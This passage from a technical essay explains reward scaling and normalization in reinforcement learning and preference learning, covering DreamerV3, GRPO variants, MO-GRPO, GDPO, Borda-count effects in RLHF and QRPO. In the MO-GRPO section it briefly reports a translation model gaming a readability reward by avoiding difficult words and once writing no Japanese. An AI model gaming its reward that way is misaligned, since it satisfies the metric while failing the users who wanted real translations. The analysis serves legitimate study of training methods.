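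But Adam cannot correct the balance between the reward and other terms in the training objective, which depends on the reward's scale. Many programs get a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are, so that they keep exploring. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the entropy bonus has weight η. The policy with the highest total picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(reward/η). If η is 1, it picks the better action 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises this to more than 99.99%, so the policy hardly explores.

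*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) describes an early percentile method for normalizing the values a program learns to predict. The method shifts and scales them so that a chosen share, such as 95%, falls between −1 and 1. Choosing 100% would keep every value in that range, but the scale would then be sensitive to outliers and could make the updates too small.

### DreamerV3's percentile scaling

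DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report that it outperformed specialized methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. The 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, lists percentile scaling among the techniques that made this possible.

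The method scales returns, which are totals of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It has four steps:

1. Find the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in the current batch of experience.
2. Update a running average of each percentile, giving the old average 99% of the weight and the new batch 1%.
3. Subtract one average from the other to get the gap S.
4. Divide the returns by S if it is above 1, and otherwise leave them unchanged.

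scaled return = return / max(1, S)

The running averages stop the scale from jumping with every batch. Since returns usually end up with a similar spread, DreamerV3 can use the same entropy weight for every task. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), which reuses the original settings, lists that weight as 0.0003.

The minimum divisor of 1 matters when rewards are rare. Before a program has found any reward, its estimated returns might vary between 0 and 0.01 only because of errors. Dividing by that gap would make these errors as large as real successes, and the policy would learn from them instead of exploring. Sullivan and colleagues explain that dividing by the standard deviation, the usual practice in earlier work, has this problem.

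However, like any minimum divisor, this one depends on the reward's original units. Dividing all the rewards in a game by 1,000 would shrink returns from a range of 0 to 100 to a range of 0 to 0.1, and the method would not scale them back up. Large rewards can also go unscaled if they are rare. Suppose 2% of returns are 1,000 and the rest are 0. Both percentiles are then 0, so the large returns stay at 1,000, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would reduce them to about 7. Action O dominated under percentile-spread scaling for the same reason.

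### A test in PPO

DreamerV3 combines so many techniques that its success does not show how much percentile scaling contributes. Sullivan and colleagues added these techniques, one at a time and all together, to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that does not learn a model of its environment. They also removed some of the techniques individually from the full set. They tested on 57 Atari games, with and without reward clipping, and on 35 simulated control tasks whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000. They ran each Atari setup three times and each control setup five times, and the whole project took more than 10,000 GPU-hours.

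They applied percentile scaling to advantages, which measure how much better an action turns out than expected, instead of to returns. They also slowed down the running averages, because returns in the control tasks could fall steadily to 0 when the averages changed too quickly.

Without reward clipping, the full set of techniques recovered most of the performance that PPO achieves with clipping. With clipping, the techniques made little difference to PPO's performance. Percentile scaling on its own helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it. Removing percentile scaling from the full set reduced performance on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

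By far the most useful technique was symlog, which replaces a value x with sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), turning 89 million into about 18. PPO learned to predict the compressed values and then converted its predictions back. This made large values easier to learn while preserving the difference between large and small rewards, which clipping removes.

Percentile scaling worked best alongside PPO's standard normalization of advantages, which already divides them by their standard deviation. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether percentiles would replace the standard deviation well. Sullivan and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to DreamerV3.

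### GRPO and the weight of each prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of G answers to each prompt, and a checker gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i, whose reward is rᵢ, is

advantage = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The normalization is a narrow form of variance scaling. Its reference distribution is the current model's answers to one prompt, so each prompt has its own unit.

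With a single reward, the division cannot change the order of the answers to a prompt. But the same model answers all the prompts, so each prompt acts like a separate objective, and the division affects how much each one counts.

Suppose a share p of the answers pass and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is p and the standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)). Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/σ, so the correct answers contribute p(1 − p)/σ = σ on average. The wrong answers contribute −σ in the same way. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use this to show that

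update = σ × (average direction towards correct answers − average direction towards wrong answers)

A direction here is the change in the model's parameters that makes an answer more likely. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ² instead of σ. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops this division for that reason and also stops dividing by the length of each answer.

| Share of answers that pass | Factor with division | Factor without division | Ratio |
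|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.22 | 0.048 | 4.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 | None |

Both versions give the largest factor to prompts that the model solves half the time, but the division gives relatively more weight to prompts that it almost always or almost never solves. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, the division raises the factor from 19% to 44% of the factor for a prompt with a 50% success rate.

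Without the division by the standard deviation of rewards, training maximizes the average success rate. With the division and large groups, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's success rate. Raising p from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to 2 arcsin √p, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds only 0.10. GRPO therefore gives almost twice as much weight to the first improvement, although both add the same number of correct answers.

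Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using success rates from 64 attempts per problem by a Llama model. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update without division by the standard deviation, and 24.7% with it. The effect is smaller with groups of eight, because the answers to such prompts often all get the same reward, so the standard deviation is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This happens for 44% of Big-Math problems at this group size. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and samples new ones.

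They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not interfere with learning another, although it can in a real model. GRPO's updates are at least twice as large at the same learning rate, which may explain part of the difference in success rates.

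### Small groups

Small groups cause a further distortion. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that the model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, any such group of eight has a success rate of at least 12.5%. The group mean therefore overestimates the model's success rate, and correct answers get too little credit.

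Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. A correct answer to this prompt would have an advantage of 4.4 if it were calculated with the true mean and standard deviation. In a group of eight, variance scaling limits the advantage of a rare action like this one to √7, or about 2.6.

### When dropping the division hardly matters

Hou compared four variants of GRPO on grade-school maths problems, training a one-billion-parameter model twice with each. The variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO was the only variant that beat a run of standard GRPO both times, scoring 52.9% and 54.4% against 52.6%, but its lead was about the size of the random variation between runs.

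The prompt mattered far more. Before training, the model solved 0.08% of problems with no examples in the prompt and 18.3% with three. At 0.08%, more than 99% of groups of eight answers contain only wrong ones, so the model has almost nothing to learn from under any normalization.

Hou also randomly reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts. This lowers the average reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.9 and raises it for a wrong answer from 0 to 0.1, which is a positive affine transformation. GRPO's normalization cancels such transformations, so only the added noise should matter. The two training runs with reversed verdicts improved 91% and 106% as much as training with a perfect checker.

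### Median and quantile baselines

Other variants change what GRPO subtracts from each reward. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged, although it can increase or reduce the noise in individual updates.

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) replaces the mean in GRPO with the median. Suppose five answers score 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 2. The second-best answer is below the mean of 0.62 but above the median of 0.4, so GRPO makes it less likely and MC-GRPO makes it more likely. MC-GRPO also divides by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) instead of the standard deviation.

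Kim checked how often small groups give an answer's advantage the wrong sign, using 128 answers per prompt to determine the correct sign. Errors were most common with two or four answers, and using the median reduced them. In a separate test, deliberately reversing more signs lowered final accuracy.

The method replaces the group's mean with its median, drawing one extra answer so that the group has a middle value. For a Qwen model trained on grade-school maths, this raised accuracy from 81.3% to 84.0% with groups of four. Drawing an extra answer but keeping the mean gave only 80.4%, so the extra answer does not explain the gain. With groups of eight, the median made almost no difference, at 84.6% compared with 84.5%. However, a larger Qwen model trained on harder problems still gained 2.6 points with groups of eight.

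When rewards are pass-or-fail and a group has an odd number of answers, the median in Kim's formula always equals the majority's reward. More than half of the distances from the median are therefore zero, and so is the median absolute deviation. This leaves only a tiny constant in the divisor to prevent division by zero. The percentile spread fails in the same way when most actions have the same value.

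In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtract a different percentile, usually the 40th, and still divide by the standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, this percentile is 0 if at most 60% of the answers are correct and 1 otherwise. If two of eight answers are correct, those two have an advantage of 2.3 and the rest have zero. If six are correct, the two wrong answers have an advantage of −2.3 and the rest have zero. The model therefore learns from rare successes on hard prompts and rare failures on easy ones. In their experiments, about 80% of answers had an advantage of zero.

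The method is meant to keep the model's choices from becoming too predictable or too random. The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems when the method was added to existing training recipes.

| Model and recipe | AIME 2024, before and after | AMC 2023, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Clip-Higher | 39.7%, 48.2% | 92.1%, 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Clip-Cov | 42.4%, 46.0% | 87.4%, 90.2% |
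| Qwen3-8B, KL-Cov | 44.9%, 44.7% | 86.0%, 88.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, GSPO | 43.8%, 47.5% | 90.0%, 89.4% |

The gains depended heavily on the recipe. Clip-Higher, which benefited most on AIME, also had the lowest accuracy there without the method.

The choice of baseline matters more when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, as with diversity bonuses and percentile-rank rewards within the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean from such rewards changes the objective. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus for differing from each other, so subtracting the mean removes the bonus.

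Gao and colleagues trained a model to match the distribution of human answers to opinion questions. With groups of two answers, GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model settled on the majority answer. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

### Normalizing the sum or each reward

Training on several rewards at once is the closest match to adding scaled utilities. The simplest approach adds the rewards and applies GRPO to the total, but this does not put them on a common scale. GRPO divides every part of the sum by the same number, so a reward with larger numbers still dominates.

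*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method instead normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

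This is variance scaling, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting, but each prompt has its own unit instead of one averaged over situations. A reward that barely varies among the answers to a prompt therefore has as much influence on that prompt as a reward that varies greatly.

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a problem with 50 actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, while MO-GRPO learned all three. But the test favoured variance scaling because the high variance came from noise. If a reward varies because some answers are much better than others, dividing by its standard deviation reduces the weight of a real difference.

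They then trained language models to translate English using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With GRPO, a Llama model learned to score well on Japanese readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and in one example it wrote no Japanese. The table shows how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred each trained model's translations to the original model's.

| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
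|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

This is better evidence than the reward scores themselves, because the models were not trained on the judge's preferences.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same method in *GDPO*, but for a different reason. Suppose each prompt has two answers, and each answer is scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. On one prompt, the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one. On another prompt, the first answer earns neither and the second earns both.

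| Total rewards of the two answers | Advantages from normalizing the sum | Advantages from normalizing each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Normalizing the sum gives both prompts the same advantages, although the second answer's lead is twice as large on the second prompt. Normalizing each reward before summing preserves this difference. GDPO then divides the summed advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not increase the size of the updates. The divisor is the same for every prompt and reward, so this step does not change their relative weights.

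Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the right format. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the division made little difference to accuracy but kept the model from learning the format at all. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. This difference in scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the model trained with ordinary GRPO, which adds the same unscaled rewards, still learned the format.

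On maths problems, Liu and colleagues used one reward for correct answers and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 29.4% accuracy on AIME problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO. For larger models, the accuracies often differed by less than one point, and GRPO was sometimes ahead. On programming problems with three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but those from GDPO had fewer bugs.

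### Equal units do not guarantee the intended balance

Even after normalizing the rewards, Liu and colleagues had little control over the result when they adjusted the weights. The model quickly learned to keep its answers short, but they became less correct. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

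Dividing by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. When half the answers are short enough, the length reward's standard deviation is 0.5, so a short answer scores 2 units more than a long one. When 15 out of 16 are short enough, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the gap is 4.1 units. Halving the weight would only bring the gap back to about 2. But ordinary GRPO was similarly insensitive to the weights, so the difference in difficulty between the two rewards probably matters too.

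Liu and colleagues had more success prioritizing correctness over length when they let only correct answers earn the length reward than when they relied on reward weights. With GDPO, this change raised a larger DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Moving and frozen statistics

GRPO, MO-GRPO and GDPO calculate their statistics from the current model's answers, so the units of the normalized rewards change as the model learns. The alternative is to calculate each reward's mean and standard deviation once, from the reference policy's outputs, and keep them fixed.

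Suppose a model trains on two pass-or-fail rewards, X and Y. At first, 50% of its answers pass X and 5% pass Y. By the end, 95% pass X and 50% pass Y. The table shows how many standard deviations separate a pass from a fail.

| Reward and statistics | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| X, moving | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Y, moving | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| X, frozen | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Y, frozen | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With moving statistics, passing Y starts worth 2.3 times as much as passing X and ends up worth less than half as much, so the model can reverse a trade-off between the rewards even though the designer never changed the weights. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version of variance voting, a similar dependence on the current policy could make an agent switch back and forth forever. Freezing the statistics makes the weighted sum a fixed function, so it is clear what the model is being trained to maximize.

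This problem does not arise when a single reward is scaled by the same unit in all situations, as in DreamerV3. Changing that unit over time then affects the step size and the balance between reward and exploration, but not the relative value of two outcomes.

Frozen statistics have the opposite weakness, because the trained model may behave very differently from the reference policy. If only 0.08% of the reference policy's answers pass, as in Hou's test without examples, the standard deviation is 0.028, and dividing by it makes a pass worth 35 units. Once half the trained model's answers pass, the scaled reward has a standard deviation of about 18 units and can overwhelm the other rewards. If no answer in the reference sample passes, the standard deviation is zero and the designer has to choose a minimum divisor.

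Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Quark Medical Alignment*. They train a medical model on rewards for correctness, usefulness, expert criteria, user feedback and format, which they put on a stable scale using Reference-Frozen Normalization. During training, they give more weight to safety risks and to areas where the model is weak, and less to rewards that duplicate each other. Giving more weight to weak areas is related to max-min training. They then add up the weighted rewards and apply GRPO to the total. The trade-offs between rewards still change during training, but because of explicit weighting rules rather than the rewards' units.

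## Percentile rewards in preference learning

People find it hard to put a number on the quality of a conversation, so developers often show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model on the reward model's scores, whose scale has to come from the comparisons.

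### What comparisons reveal about scale

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

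Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, but doubling the rewards turns a 73% chance into 88%. The data therefore determine a unit for the rewards but not a zero point.

In this unit, the gap in reward between two answers reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of choices favour an answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6. If only 60% favour the safer of two medical treatments, because the difference is hard to see, the gap is 0.4. If everyone always makes the same choice, the best-fitting gap is infinite, unless the developer adds a penalty for large rewards.

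### Borda count under hidden context

A 60–40 split can also mean that people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. The paper proves that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any reward.

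The result follows from the condition for the best fit. If no small change to r(a) can improve the predictions, then

Σ over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ over b of P(a preferred to b)

The right-hand side is proportional to a's Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. A penalty for large rewards does not affect this order.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks within each context. So a developer who pools comparisons from people with different objectives ranks answers by a weighted sum of percentile ranks, perhaps without knowing it. If 60% of annotators judged the actions in the running example by objective A and 40% by objective B, the reward model would rank Q above P and both above O, as percentile rank did.

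Like any ranks, percentile rewards don't reflect the size of each preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 50 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 9.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour omitting the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

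The learned ranking does match expected utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer independently. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated a case where this condition fails, using the numbers from 0 to 1 as alternatives. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability. Each alternative's expected utility therefore equals its number, so 1 is the best alternative. But the Borda count of 1 is only 0.55, the same as for the alternative 0.45. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda counts.

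No algorithm can always recover the order of expected utilities from such comparisons, because populations with different utilities can produce the same data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that working out the mix of preferences in a population requires rankings of at least three answers.

Hidden context also arises when developers combine objectives. In one public dataset, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

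Their remedy is to predict a distribution of utilities for each answer and score the answer by the 1st percentile of that distribution. An answer that is very helpful but harmful then gets a low score. One version of this method reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at predicting which answer people found more helpful fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Changing which answers annotators compare

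A Borda count is an average over alternatives, so it depends on how often each alternative appears. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y always beats Z. If each comparison samples two answers independently, an answer's score is its average chance of beating a randomly sampled answer, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

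| How often each draw gives X, Y and Z | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.300 |
| 45%, 45% and 10% | 0.555 | 0.505 | 0.230 |

The reward model ranks Y highest in the first case and X highest in the second, although the annotators' preferences are the same in both. When X and Y are equally common, Y ranks highest if Z makes up more than 20% of the draws. Z ranks last in both cases, but its share of the draws affects whether X or Y ranks highest, because Y always beats Z and X often doesn't.

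The same thing can happen in the running example. If annotators compared only P, Q and O instead of all 1,000 actions, P would win 60% of its comparisons and Q only 50%, which would reverse their order.

In the first row, Y wins even though a majority prefers X to each of the other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda Rule, and warns that contributors who understand the rule could influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that reweighting the data used to fit the Bradley-Terry model can make the model respect pairwise majorities.

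### How much average utility the method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a training method's worst-case loss by its distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data, in the worst case. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). With a higher β, people choose the option with higher utility more often.

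If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about β/2 when β is large. If people choose their worst answer over their best 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

The loss arises because σ flattens out. With β at 4.6, someone who gains a full unit of utility from an answer chooses it 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above chance. Someone who gains 0.01 chooses it about 1.15 points above chance. Per unit of utility, the weak preference moves the win rate about 2.3 times as much as the strong one. A small group with strong preferences and a large group with weak ones can then cancel out, leaving every win rate at 50% even though one answer is worth 2.3 times as much on average as the others.

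Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), which doesn't use a reward model. NLHF looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat more than half the time. The table gives the distortion for large β.

| Setting | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence, answers drawn independently | Between about β and β²/4 | About β/2 |
| Limited KL divergence from the reference policy | Can grow exponentially with β | About β/2 |
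| Limited KL divergence, answers in a pair not drawn independently | No upper bound | About β/2 |

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the policy can give. Suppose β is 4.6 and there are three answers.

| Group | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If c appears 200 times as often as a or b, then a and b face c in nearly all their comparisons. Both usually lose, but b wins 4.9% of the time and a 4.6%, because the minority strongly prefers b. The reward model therefore ranks b above a. That would be harmless if the policy could choose c, but the KL limit prevents this if the reference policy almost never produces c. RLHF then picks b, whose average utility is 0.04, over a, whose average is 0.21.

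Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of c in a uniform sample would have the same effect as making c common, so this is another form of the duplicate problem. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the reference policy. Their results also apply to Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Under some ways of choosing pairs, the gap in average utility between the top-ranked model and the best one has no upper bound.

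### Calibrated rewards and best-of-n

A developer who already has a reward model can choose the reference distribution. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer's calibrated reward as its mid-rank among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Without ties, these mid-ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so all prompts have the same scale. Raw rewards lack this common scale. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted the raw scores of 100 answers to each of ten prompts against their ranks, the relationship differed from prompt to prompt.

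A policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the reference policy because, as noted earlier, ranks equal chances of winning. Training on calibrated rewards with a KL penalty therefore maximizes the win rate minus the penalty.

For best-of-n, the win rate has a simple formula. It equals the average rank of the best of n reference answers, which without ties is the same as for the highest of any n independent draws:

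win rate of best-of-n = n/(n + 1)

This gives a win rate of 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 99, whatever the reward model or the prompt. Ties can lower the win rate considerably. If rewards are pass-or-fail and 5% of answers pass, best-of-4 has a win rate of only 57%, because usually all four answers fail.

Developers often use best-of-n after training too, by having the model write several answers and showing the user only the best. InfAlign trains models for this use. It aims for the best of n answers from the trained model to beat the best of n from the reference policy. A policy that occasionally writes an excellent answer may then be better than one that is reliably good.

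Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformation of the reward turns this aim into an ordinary RLHF problem. Since calibrated rewards always have the same distribution, they can search for one in a simple simulation and reuse it for any model. For N = 4, replacing a calibrated reward u with e^(10u) works almost as well as the best transformation they found. A step from rank 0.9 to 1 then counts 55 times as much as a step from 0.5 to 0.6. For safety, they assume that an attacker will try N times and keep the worst answer, so they use −e^(−10u), which gives the most weight to steps between the lowest ranks.

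The experiments used small PaLM 2 models and estimated each rank from 100 reference answers per prompt. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound, all the estimated ranks for a prompt are within 14 percentile points of the true ones with 95% confidence. Compared with the best existing method, the transformed rewards raised win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries under best-of-4, and by up to 5% for harmlessness when an attacker keeps the worst answer. Without a transformation, calibrated rewards gave higher ordinary win rates than the alternatives for helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same for summaries. A larger reward model scored the results and agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

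### QRPO and the exact normalizing constant

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use percentile ranks to solve a different problem. With a reward R and a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy has a known formula:

best policy's probability of y = (reference probability of y) × e^(R(y)/λ) / Z

The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and equals the average of e^(R/λ) over the reference policy's answers. Taking logarithms gives

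λ × ln(best policy's probability of y / reference probability of y) = R(y) − λ ln Z

If Z is known, a developer can compute the right-hand side for any stored answer and adjust the model until the left-hand side matches it. This is ordinary regression and, unlike GRPO, it doesn't require new answers from the model during training.

Z is hard to estimate because a few answers with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards have a standard normal distribution and λ is 0.1. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, avoids estimating Z by training on pairs of answers to the same prompt, for which Z cancels out. But DPO uses only which answer in each pair is better and discards the other information in the reward.

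QRPO replaces the reward with its percentile rank. The reference policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is an integral that anyone can calculate:

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(t/λ) dt = λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)

For λ = 0.1, Z is about 2,200 and λ ln Z is 0.77, so training makes answers with ranks above 0.77 more likely and those with lower ranks less likely. The top answer becomes ten times as likely and the median answer about a fifteenth as likely. No answer can become much more than 1/λ times as likely, so the target policy has nearly the same kind of cap as a quantilizer.

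The target policy also resembles best-of-n, which multiplies an answer's probability by n × rank^(n − 1). Apart from the constant n, this factor is e^((n − 1) ln rank), so best-of-n is the best policy for a reward of ln(rank) when λ is 1/(n − 1). For λ = 0.1, this gives best-of-11, which has a win rate of 92%. QRPO uses the rank instead of its logarithm, and its target policy has a win rate of 90% at the same λ.

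QRPO has to estimate the ranks from a sample of 1 to 20 answers per prompt, which it draws from the reference policy and scores before training. A training answer's estimated rank is the share of these sampled scores that its own score equals or exceeds. With one reference answer, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, but it is correct on average, so the errors can partly cancel out over many prompts.

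Extra reference answers help most when the training answers also come from the reference policy. For a training answer with a true rank of 0.5, the estimated rank has a standard error of 0.5 with one reference answer and 0.11 with twenty. In the experiments, performance in this setting improved steadily with more reference answers.

Using more reference answers barely helped when the training answers came from a stronger model, and one to three were enough. Most of the stronger model's answers lie in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where they beat nearly every reference answer. With 20 reference answers, an answer with a true rank of 0.99 beats all of them 82% of the time, and one with a true rank of 0.999 does so 98% of the time, so both usually get an estimated rank of 1. Telling them apart would take hundreds of reference answers and change little, because their true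 ranks differ by only 0.009, however different their rewards are.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that train on pairs of answers, and trained 225 models with each method. DPO and SimPO use only which answer is better, while REBEL uses the difference in reward. The table shows the best models' win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
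|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO used only one reference answer per prompt for Magpie-Air and three for UltraFeedback. It clearly beat the other methods with Llama, but with Mistral its lead was small or absent. On LeetCode problems, the reward was the share of tests passed. QRPO raised a Llama model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%, REBEL 26.1% and SimPO 22.3%.

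These results show that percentile ranks can work well, but not that ranks are better than raw rewards. REBEL is the closest comparison because it uses the size of the reward, but it also trains on pairs, so either difference could explain QRPO's lead over REBEL.

### A log-sigmoid centred on a percentile

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a percentile only to choose a reference point. They count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a reference answer with reward r_ref, and replace the reward with the logarithm of the probability that it is good:

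transformed reward = ln σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward rises one for one with the original far below the reference point, r_ref, and levels off towards 0 above it. By default, r_ref is the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards for the prompt. Subtracting r_ref cancels the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry rewards, which would otherwise affect where the curve levels off.

Suppose one answer would beat the reference answer 99% of the time and another would beat it 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry rewards differ by 2.3, so training on raw rewards with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability to the first's by ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01.

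When there are several objectives, Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards. If the judgments are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every objective.

| Answer | Chance of being good on the first objective | Chance of being good on the second | Sum of raw rewards | Chance of being good on both |
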